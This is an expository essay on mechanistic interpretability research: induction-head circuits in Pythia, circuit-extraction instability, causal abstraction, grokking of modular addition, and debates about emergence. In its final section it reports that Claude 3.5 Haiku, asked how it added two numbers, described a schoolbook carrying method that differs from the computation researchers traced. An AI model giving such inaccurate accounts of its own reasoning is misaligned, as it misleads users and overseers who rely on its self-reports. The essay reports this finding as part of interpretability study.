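*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites later findings that complicate this account. Induction heads copy rare tokens less well, although nothing in the two steps depends on how common a token is. Models can also produce similar repetition through different internal computations, so a model that copies isn't necessarily using induction heads. But some evidence suggests that the heads matter beyond plain copying. In a study of step-by-step reasoning in Meta's Llama-2 7B, heads that researchers had identified from induction alone kept accuracy above 90 per cent on every type of subtask.

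### Moving attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

A more direct test is to give a model the attention patterns before it has learned them. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues did this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), using Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies, or checkpoints, from throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten training runs at each size with different random seeds. Each run has 154 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 training steps apart after the early stages.

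The researchers looked at four tasks:

- Copying: the model sees a string of digits, then the same string without its last digit, and has to supply that digit.
- In-context repetition: the model has to complete a word that appeared earlier, such as "atten-" with "tion".
- Pattern completion: the model has to continue a numbered list.
- Indirect object identification: the model reads about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient.

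They used one prompt per task and counted the ability as present once the correct token was the most likely. Models did not lose an ability after gaining it, so a binary search through the checkpoints could find when it appeared.

All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned the copying task, but some runs of smaller models never did. Seeds had already produced large differences in the scores of finished models, and here they also affected when models learned to copy. Runs of the same size learned at widely different points in training, though larger models learned earlier on average. The model's probability for the correct token stayed very low until one checkpoint and was much higher at the next.

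Baherwani and colleagues present this as an answer to Schaeffer's argument about metrics, since probability is a continuous measure, but the answer is incomplete. A probability that rises from one in a million to one in a thousand looks flat on an ordinary graph, even though the loss on that token has halved. The checkpoints are also about 2 billion training tokens apart, so a change that looks instant may have been gradual. The attention patterns are better evidence of a real break. Two of the relevant heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to attending to the previous token and to the token that the model had to copy.

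The patching test compared the first checkpoint that solved a prompt with the one just before it. For each head, the researchers recorded how the later model distributed its attention over the prompt. They then ran the earlier model on the same prompt and replaced one head's attention pattern with the later one. They changed nothing else, so the information the head carried from each position still came from the earlier model. They discarded heads that were only learning to attend to the first token, which is common and has little to do with the task, and kept the 16 heads whose patches most raised the probability of the correct answer. Patching all 16 together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and patching fewer recovered less.

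The earlier model could therefore already do most of what copying requires once its heads attended to the right places. This is stronger evidence than timing alone, because the experimenters changed the attention patterns and the ability appeared. But they chose the heads and measured the effect on the same prompt, which probably exaggerates the effect. Copying also consists mostly of finding the right token, so an attention pattern that points to that token gives the earlier model much of the solution.

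The heads also varied somewhat from prompt to prompt. For seven runs of the largest model, the researchers compared the top 16 heads on different copying prompts. On average, two sets shared 23 per cent of their combined heads, against about 5 per cent for random sets. In one run the overlap was barely above chance. Models also became able to solve different examples of the same task at different times, which may mean that a model learns how to copy before it learns all the situations in which to do so.

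### Why an attention pattern can take so long to learn

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks where they knew the pattern. In one task, the model saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. The loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus, and each step came from learning one output bit. At one step, two heads shifted their attention to the three relevant inputs. Because these steps appeared in the loss itself, they can't have come from plotting probabilities instead of their logarithms.

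When each output depended on eight of the 16 input bits, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. Adding a bias towards the correct attention pattern let it learn the task in under 1,000. With 32 input bits, models usually failed unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them. In a second task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Models learned this rule when the rows were short, but made no progress in 10,000 steps when each row had 512 cells. With a bias towards the correct cells, they began to learn after about 100 steps, however long the rows were.

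These results suggest why a transformer may go a long time without improving and then improve suddenly. Until some head attends to roughly the right positions, the rest of the network has little useful information. More heads helped on both tasks, and the researchers suggest this is because each head is an independent chance to find a pattern. The difficulty also depends on the network's design. MLP-Mixer, which combines positions with fixed learned weights instead of attention, learned the bit task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the rows of cells.

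The comparison with induction heads is imperfect because the right positions are fixed in advance in the artificial tasks, whereas an induction head has to attend to a different place in every prompt. The researchers say that attention patterns that vary with the prompt may behave differently, and that nobody knows whether the findings extend to more sophisticated abilities or to models with over a billion parameters.

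### Seventy-five circuits for one task

The common phrase "the induction circuit" implies that each model has one definite set of parts for copying. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from the same frequency band. A fifth, control condition mixed the bands and sampled words in proportion to their frequency. The researchers used three sets of prompts per condition and found a circuit for each set in each model, 75 in total.

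Their method treats a model as a network of attention heads and MLP blocks (which process each position separately). An edge connects two of these components if the later one can take the earlier one's output as input. An algorithm called ACDC finds a circuit by testing edges one at a time. It replaces the signal on an edge with its value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones, and removes the edge if the model's output changes by less than a set threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit. In the largest model, which has about 80,000 edges, the circuit had about 2,300 on average.

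The circuits for different bands looked different, and in the four larger models those for rare words contained more edges. The table gives the overlap between two circuits, which is the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. It also gives the accuracy gains, in percentage points, when the researchers added the edges found only in one band's circuit to the edges common to all five conditions.

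| | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, same band | 0.795 | 0.589 | 0.446 | 0.478 | 0.385 |
| Overlap, different bands | 0.763 | 0.557 | 0.430 | 0.465 | 0.366 |
| Gain on the band's own words | 12.2 | 30.4 | 45.0 | 51.3 | 75.6 |
| Gain on other bands' words | 9.9 | 28.2 | 43.4 | 48.5 | 73.3 |

Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was too consistent to be chance. But edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones, while adding the same number of random edges gained only 1 to 3 points. Someone who compared only the lists of edges might therefore wrongly conclude that the model had separate machinery for rare and common words. The researchers call this mismatch between the edge lists and the edges' effects phantom specialisation.

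Most of the variation between circuits comes from the extraction process. In the largest model, two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.385 share about 56 per cent of their edges, even though both came from prompts of the same kind. Circuits from different sets of prompts still performed equally well on one another's test questions. Knowing which words a circuit came from barely helps to predict how well it copies.

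The researchers also tested how much of a circuit was necessary. The edges common to all five conditions gave 71 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 per cent in the largest. Adding the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in all models above 70 million parameters. They left the smallest model out of this estimate because it was already poor at the task.

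Redundancy explains how this can happen. If a model has two routes that can each carry the same information, removing one changes little, so the algorithm discards it and the other becomes essential. A slight difference between two sets of prompts can decide which route survives. This can happen thousands of times in one extraction, and every resulting circuit will pass the test even though others would pass too. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues had already found several perfect circuits in the same network, and several interpretations of the same circuit, by studying networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

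### Scoring by component or by connection

Many earlier studies missed this problem because of how they scored circuits. Most tested a circuit by keeping its components and all their outgoing edges, even those the search had removed. If a head has 40 outgoing edges and the circuit contains only two of them, this test leaves all 40 working. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation and compare it with a stricter test that keeps only the edges in the circuit.

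They scored the edges common to all five conditions both ways. Keeping whole components raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. A circuit that looked nearly complete when scored by its components could therefore be missing most of the connections it needed. The component-level description groups many sets of edges together, which is useful for finding which heads take part in copying but doesn't show whether the listed connections are enough.

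To check that their method could find real specialisation, the researchers tested it on a task designed to produce it. They trained ten small transformers to follow two rules, with a cue at the start of each prompt to show which applied. The first rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the second was to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged the copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLP blocks did the opposite.

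In all six models, the method correctly found two mechanisms. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. The edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method therefore probably would not have missed an equally clean separation between rare and common words. But the researchers chose two rules that use very different components, and acknowledge that the control doesn't show whether the method could detect competing mechanisms in an ordinary pretrained model.

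A small difference between the bands remained even in the copying task. The extra edges helped their own band about 2 points more than they helped the others, a statistically significant difference in all five models. The researchers attribute it to the corrupted prompts, since it vanished when they set the removed signals to zero. That is weak evidence, because zeroing also left the larger models barely able to copy, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. When the researchers used average signals instead, the three largest models showed a larger advantage of about 5 to 7 points, but it was not statistically significant. Modest real specialisation is therefore still possible.

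Another test swapped the activations at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output then matched the prompt that supplied the activations at least 94 per cent of the time, whichever bands were involved. The swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the activations may already contain the answer. The test therefore shows that the bands represent a finished answer in the same way, but not that they reach it by the same steps. The processing did differ in one respect, since the model's intermediate predictions settled on the answer later for rare words than for common ones.

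They repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, using a choice between "is" and "are". The circuits again differed between frequency bands and again worked across them, except that one model had a reliable advantage of 1.9 points on the band its circuit came from. Both tasks are simple, all the models belong to one family, and frequency was the only property of the words that varied. The method also includes or excludes each edge for the whole prompt and treats each component as a single unit, so it would miss specialisation at particular positions or in particular features. The results don't establish whether the model has several complete routes for copying or the search is just unstable.

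### How to test whether a network implements an algorithm

A list of edges doesn't explain what the edges compute, so researchers propose an algorithm, such as "find the previous A and copy what followed", and ask whether the network implements it. Causal abstraction formalizes this question. It requires the algorithm and the network to give the same answers to ordinary inputs and to respond in matching ways to interventions.

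The test needs a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under that mapping if the following two procedures always give the same result:

- intervene on the network, let it finish, and translate its state into the algorithm's variables;
- translate the input and the intervention first, and then run the algorithm with them.

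In an interchange intervention, researchers run a model on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the corresponding swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. The task is logical "and", where the output should be true only if both inputs are true. The algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, and then combines them. The network takes inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and computes

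h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8,

where a positive output means true. It gets all four cases right. Now suppose that h₁ stands for the first input and h₂ for the second. Run the network on (0, 1) and replace h₁ with its value from (1, 1). The algorithm would now have two true inputs and answer true. But the network has h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 0.94, so its output is −0.26, or false. Under this mapping, the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

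The failure comes from the mapping. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20° recovers x₁ and x₂ exactly. Swapping the first of these recovered values makes the output 0.08, which counts as true, and every other swap works as well. The network contained both variables, but each was spread across the two neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed a method that searches for the best rotation automatically. It found a perfect match between a trained network and an algorithm that compares two pairs of objects and then checks whether both comparisons gave the same result.

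Even a perfect match can be misleading. The same researchers trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They found a variable that seemed to represent, with 100 per cent accuracy, whether the first word entails the second. It turned out to consist of separate representations of the two words, from which the model had not yet computed the relation at that point.

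### When the mapping does the computing

Rotations are simple mappings, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a simple mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it, provided that five assumptions hold:

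1. The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as finite strings of tokens can.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some setting of its activations that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

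The theorem covers swaps between values that real inputs can produce, which are the swaps researchers normally test. Roughly, it holds because the mapping can compute the algorithm itself. Each layer still contains all the information in the input, so a complicated enough mapping can recover the input and calculate the values of the algorithm's variables. After a swap, the mapping can set the activations to ones that lead to the answer the algorithm requires, so the network only has to keep the information and produce the output.

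The second and third assumptions can fail in particular networks, but the experiments suggest that the problem is real. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on naming the recipient in a sentence about two people. Their algorithm has a single inner variable, the order in which the names appear. With flexible mappings made of small neural networks, they got near-perfect accuracy even for models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that could not do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

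One reply is to allow only simple mappings, usually linear ones such as rotations. In the largest model tested, the accuracy of the linear mapping rose over training roughly as the model's own performance did, and approached 100 per cent only once training had finished. Linear mappings could therefore be used to distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, unlike the most flexible mapping. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear test could miss. They lean towards the linear assumption in this case but say they can't justify it formally. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that even a linear mapping can perform part of the computation credited to the model.

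A second reply is to test the mapping on new material. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the accuracy of the flexible mapping fell sharply. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on unseen inputs. Together the two replies seem adequate for ordinary use. A researcher should prefer the simplest mapping that works, check it on inputs that weren't used to find it, and compare the result with a network that has random weights. Researchers must still judge what counts as simple enough. If mappings can be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm fits, much as every property of a model's replies is reducible if definitions can be arbitrarily long.

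This problem affects the patching tests on copying less, because Baherwani's team transferred attention patterns directly from one checkpoint to another, without a trained mapping that could itself have learned to copy.

### Which parts of the explanation are definite

Researchers have a short derivation that predicts copying and that they can test by intervention, but it is approximate. The circuits for the four larger Pythia models needed hundreds or thousands of edges to keep at least 80 per cent of each model's accuracy, and the two-step description leaves most of those edges out. Many of the edges specific to one band belong to heads with diffuse attention or heads that mostly attend to the start of the text, and it isn't clear why these edges help the model copy.

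The derivation also does not pick out a single list of parts. The roles of the components are much more stable across conditions than the connections between them. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, Bayat Makou and colleagues found 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head, and all 25 were in the part of the circuit that every condition shared. "The model copies by induction" is therefore a better-supported claim than "the model copies through these 2,300 connections". Induction here involves many heads, so removing one may have little effect.

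Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against inferring a component's role from the damage caused by removing it. In their example, suddenly silencing a brain region in zebra finches stops the birds singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region they recover their song. The sudden silencing disrupts other regions that normally receive its signals, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the region itself does. In language models, the effect of removing a head can instead understate its role, because later components partly compensate.

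Hu and colleagues cite work on Pythia in which the algorithm for a task stayed roughly the same during training and across model sizes, while the attention heads that carried it out changed. A monitor that watches particular heads could stop working after further training, even if the model still copies in the same way.

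## Modular addition in small networks

The two-step account of copying leaves out most of the connections that a real model uses. Researchers have come much closer to a complete derivation for one other task, modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a small transformer does this. Replacing the network's outputs with a short formula lowered the loss. This makes modular addition a good test of the claim that the abilities of neural networks are irreducible.

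### Memorising first, generalising later

On a clock face, 10 o'clock plus 5 hours is 3 o'clock. Modular addition works the same way with any modulus P. The numbers run from 0 to P − 1, and the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by P. Nanda and colleagues used P = 113, which allows 113 × 113 = 12,769 questions. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads on a random 30 per cent of these questions and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 57 comes after 56.

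The network soon got all the training questions right but still did badly on questions it had not seen, which means it had memorised the answers. The researchers kept training it on the same questions, and after around 10,000 passes its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed jump in 2022 and called it grokking. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) lists later reports of grokking in other tasks, including finding greatest common divisors and classifying images.

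This jump happens within a single network during training, unlike the one in GPT-3's arithmetic. It also doesn't come from all-or-nothing marking, because the loss on unseen questions, a continuous measure, drops suddenly too.

### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network works in four steps.

1. It places each number on a circle. The number a becomes the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), with w = 2πk/P. The whole number k is the frequency, and it sets how many times the numbers from 0 to P − 1 wind around the circle.
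2. It combines the two numbers by adding their angles, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). For the right answer the angle is a whole number of turns, so the score is 1, the highest possible.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

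Take 3 + 5 modulo 7. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1, and each answer c scores cos(2πk(8 − c)/7):

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the next-highest answers, 0 and 2. Those two score poorly with k = 2, so adding the second frequency widens the gap to 1.60.

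The extra frequencies matter more for larger moduli. With P = 113, any single frequency gives the right answer a lead of only about 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which give a lead of about 2.4 if weighted equally.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, over all questions and all possible answers. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so most of what the formula leaves out seems to have been noise. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse, while keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Most of the neurons also fit the account. The researchers replaced 433 of the 512 with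 simple formulas that each use a single frequency, which raised the loss by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged.

This is a reduction in Nagel's sense, and its definitions fit on a page. It is slightly approximate, though, and it didn't at first explain how neurons that can only set negative values to zero compute the products in step 2.

The pattern is real by Dennett's test, since the rule "add and take the remainder after dividing by 113" can replace a table of all the answers. But nobody could use that rule to predict what happens if someone deletes frequency 42, because that requires knowledge of the circuit.

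### Smooth changes before the jump

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They used two measures. Restricted loss is the loss on the network's scores after removing everything except the five key frequencies, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions after removing only those frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. The two measures divide training into three phases:

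- Memorisation, up to about 1,400 passes. Excluded loss falls along with ordinary training loss, because the network is not yet using the key frequencies.
- Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400 passes. Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while the ordinary losses on training and test questions stay flat.
- Cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000 passes. The network sheds the memorised answers, and test loss suddenly drops.

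The general algorithm is therefore largely in place before the test score starts to improve. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which interferes with the general one until cleanup removes it.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a form of regularisation that penalises large weights during training. Once the network has memorised the training questions, its loss on them is close to zero and has little effect on the weights, but the penalty still pushes the network towards a solution with smaller weights. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. However, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) reports grokking without any regularisation in simpler two-layer networks with a different loss function.

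These measures show that a jump in performance can have a gradual cause, but they are less useful for warning that a jump is coming. Calculating restricted loss requires knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, and the researchers identified those from the finished network. They also tracked how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing which ones, but this concentration rose sharply only during cleanup. The researchers acknowledge that they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

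### Clocks and pizzas

The four steps require the network to multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, which attention can do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention so that it couldn't multiply. The networks still learned modular addition, but by a different method. The researchers called the original algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza.

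The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on a clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line from 3 to 9. Each sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest, which divides the disc into slices. This requires taking absolute values, which ordinary neurons do easily.

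The method fails for opposite points. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The score formula shows the same weakness:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

In the example with modulus 7 and k = 1, the clock's lead is 0.38 for every pair that adds to 8. The pizza's lead is 0.38 for 4 + 4, 0.23 for 3 + 5 and 0.08 for 2 + 6. A second frequency helps here too, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another.

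Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference using a modulus of 59. When they kept only one circle in a network with fixed attention, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the one-circle scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. A network with ordinary attention scored 100 per cent with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b. As they varied attention strength and network width, they found sharp switches between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel.

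Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this apparent case of multiple realisation in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They reanalysed networks released by Zhong's team, examining the values that enter the first layer of neurons after attention. In a clock network these values should lie on the edge of a circle, whereas the averaging in a pizza network should spread them over a disc. They found the same disc in both the supposed clock network and the pizza network, with two dimensions capturing more than 99 per cent of the variation. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

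That result weakens the claim of two separate algorithms, but it doesn't remove the difference Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs. Their scale runs from 0, where the score for the right answer depends entirely on a − b, to 1, where it doesn't depend on a − b at all. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. The two networks seem to start the same way and diverge later. Whether they count as using one algorithm or two depends on which quantities a researcher compares.

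### A discovery or a looser summary?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention all carry out one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact Chinese Remainder Theorem breaks one large problem into smaller ones. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share a given remainder form a set called a coset, and the answer is the one number in this range that belongs to both cosets.

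A neuron can represent a coset by responding to a wave of the right frequency. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the wave cos(2π × 11a/66) repeats every six numbers, so the neuron's response depends only on the remainder after division by 6 and is the same for 1, 7 and 13. With modulus 67, which is prime, moving six places takes the wave through 66/67 of a cycle, so 1 and 7 get nearly the same value and the neuron groups them only roughly. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. On their account, the network uses several frequencies to produce several rough groupings, and its answer is the number consistent with all of them.

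The researchers first hypothesised that networks learn the exact theorem whenever the modulus can be factored. This was wrong, since networks often learned only one frequency that gave exact cosets, along with others that didn't. They could see no important difference between the two kinds of neuron, so they widened the definition to include both.

The paper's central theorem is that neurons of a certain simple form respond only to approximate cosets. According to an appendix, any neuron that follows a sine wave would satisfy it. A wave is positive on one stretch of each cycle, and the definition counts any such stretch as an approximate coset. The theorem therefore adds nothing if we already know that the neurons follow waves. This gives some reason for concern that the definition is so broad that a universal law based on it has little content.

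The experiments had more chance of failing. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers and many settings, then replaced the neurons with fitted sine waves. In networks without attention, a sum of one wave in the input a and one in the input b was enough to keep accuracy at 100 per cent. Transformers needed more complicated waves after the first layer. This is good evidence that networks with very different designs use waves to do modular addition.

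The team also showed that a few frequencies are enough. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random for modulus n. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires 4 frequencies when n = 113 and 8 when n = 10,000. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The exception is networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding (the step that turns each number into a list of learned values), which use every possible frequency, or 29 for modulus 59. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why this happens.

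But the formula follows from adding cosines, as Nanda's algorithm already did, and doesn't depend on remainders. Networks trained with modulus 66 tended to learn frequencies with exact cosets, and this result is the most specific to the new description. Adding waves alone wouldn't obviously produce this tendency. The researchers suggest that exact cosets reduce approximation error.

The shared waves are therefore a discovery about these networks, while the name "Chinese Remainder Theorem" is mostly a looser summary. A good test of an abstract description is whether it predicts the effects of damage without help from the details. The Chinese Remainder Theorem description predicts that a network with fewer frequencies will confuse answers that look alike on the remaining circles, but this also follows from the cosine formula. We still need the details of the circuit to predict that one damaged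 network will fail at particular values of a − b and another won't.

Similar structures appear in other kinds of learning system. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement as a consistent finding across studies of modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports features with a related repeating structure in a learning method that doesn't use a neural network. The structure probably comes from the task more than from anything specific to transformers.

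### Five conditions for emergence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that most claims of emergence in language models rest on the wrong evidence. They say a surprising or sudden gain in a score is not enough, and that the network must also have formed new coarse-grained variables that help produce the behaviour and screen off details such as individual weights. They list five conditions and say "emergence" typically applies when at least some hold. The evidence that the small network meets these conditions is mixed.

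- Scaling: adding more components of the same kind should produce a new internal organisation. Nanda and colleagues kept the size of the network fixed, so their main result doesn't show this. The switches that Zhong and colleagues saw at different widths are some evidence for it, though the organisation on either side is about equally simple.
- Criticality: the system should change rapidly as some control variable changes. Test loss drops suddenly during training, but the circuit behind it forms gradually, so the network meets this condition only in its outward performance.
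- Compression: the network should use a compressed representation internally. It does, since ten quantities, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, do nearly all the work. When the researchers removed those ten directions from the neurons' output, the network did worse than uniform guessing.
- Novel bases: the network should find a new "alphabet" for encoding regularities. This is the clearest success, because the inputs were 113 unrelated tokens and the sines and cosines formed during training.
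- Generalisation: an ability gained on one task should help with different tasks. The network generalises to new sums, but it has no tokens for anything except these 113 numbers and the equals sign. It can't add modulo 114, let alone do anything else.

Two of the five criteria clearly hold for the network, and the others hold partly or not at all. On the internal criterion that Krakauer and colleagues care about most, the case for emergence is stronger for the network than for the language models they discuss.

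They use "knowledge-out" for systems such as crystals and gases, in which many simple, nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour, and "knowledge-in" for living things, economies and language models, which absorb structure from a complex environment. They would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had in effect programmed it into the system. This is another reason for caution here, because this network's training rewarded only modular addition.

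These two parts of their view conflict here. The training data specified the answers but contained no circles, frequencies or trigonometry, and a memorised table would have fit it equally well. To find out whether a network has a new internal organisation, it seems better to look for that organisation directly than to exclude abilities because somebody trained for them.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, by which they mean using a few ideas to solve many kinds of problem. The adding network doesn't do this, and they don't think anyone has shown that language models do either.

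### What "irreducible" can mean here

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík takes the opposite view of language models. He argues that they have genuine emergent properties, which arise from cooperation among simple components "without being reducible to their individual behaviours", and that nobody can analytically derive the large-scale behaviour of such networks from the activity of their neurons. The second claim has at least three possible readings, and the small network gives a different result for each.

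If "emergent" means that no single neuron can do modular addition, then the network's ability to do it is emergent. But this is only novelty in Butterfield's sense, and a complete derivation of the ability from lower-level mechanisms doesn't rule out that kind of novelty.

If calling the ability emergent means that it can't be derived even from the neurons and connections together, the small network is a counterexample. The derivation uses two identities from school trigonometry and a sum of cosines, and it doesn't need the infinite limits that Butterfield's own examples rely on. Gromov went further and wrote down formulas for the weights of a two-layer network that does modular arithmetic, so one can build such a network without training it. Together, these results seem to provide everything a reduction could.

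A weaker claim is that nobody can predict what a network will learn, or when. Havlík stresses how sensitive training is, citing a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the result as much as starting again with new random weights. The weaker claim still stands, since Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict when grokking would happen. But it concerns how a network develops, and a finished network can be fully explained without knowing how it got there.

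Havlík could reply that he was writing about language models, which are too large for such derivations to be possible in practice. His example is a network that recognises cats, whose knowledge is spread over so many weights that people generally can't restate it as rules. That reasonably describes the present state of knowledge, but it doesn't show that language models differ in kind from small networks.

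Failed attempts to reduce an ability to simpler mechanisms are weak evidence that it is irreducible, because researchers may not have tried the right variables, as happened with modular multiplication. Small networks also grok multiplication, and researchers had concluded that they use a messier algorithm than for addition, because the weights seemed to involve every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from describing the weights in terms suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, since 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which gives 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, multiplication becomes addition, and the same weights involve only a few frequencies, as they do for addition.

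### Addition in a production model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial chat models, which was trained on much more than sums, adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation and tested the resulting account by intervening on the original. They found two parallel routes. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other finds the last digit using something like a stored table in which 6 and 9 give 5. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as taught in schools, which is not the method the researchers found.

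Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, so part of Haiku's ability to add is the task that the small networks learn. But the trace shows stored combinations of digits, whereas Nanda and colleagues found rotations. The loose description "combine several rough groupings of the answer and choose the number on which they agree" fits Haiku about as well as it fits a pizza network. It would also fit a person who estimates a total and then checks the last digit, so it gives an engineer little information about any one of them.

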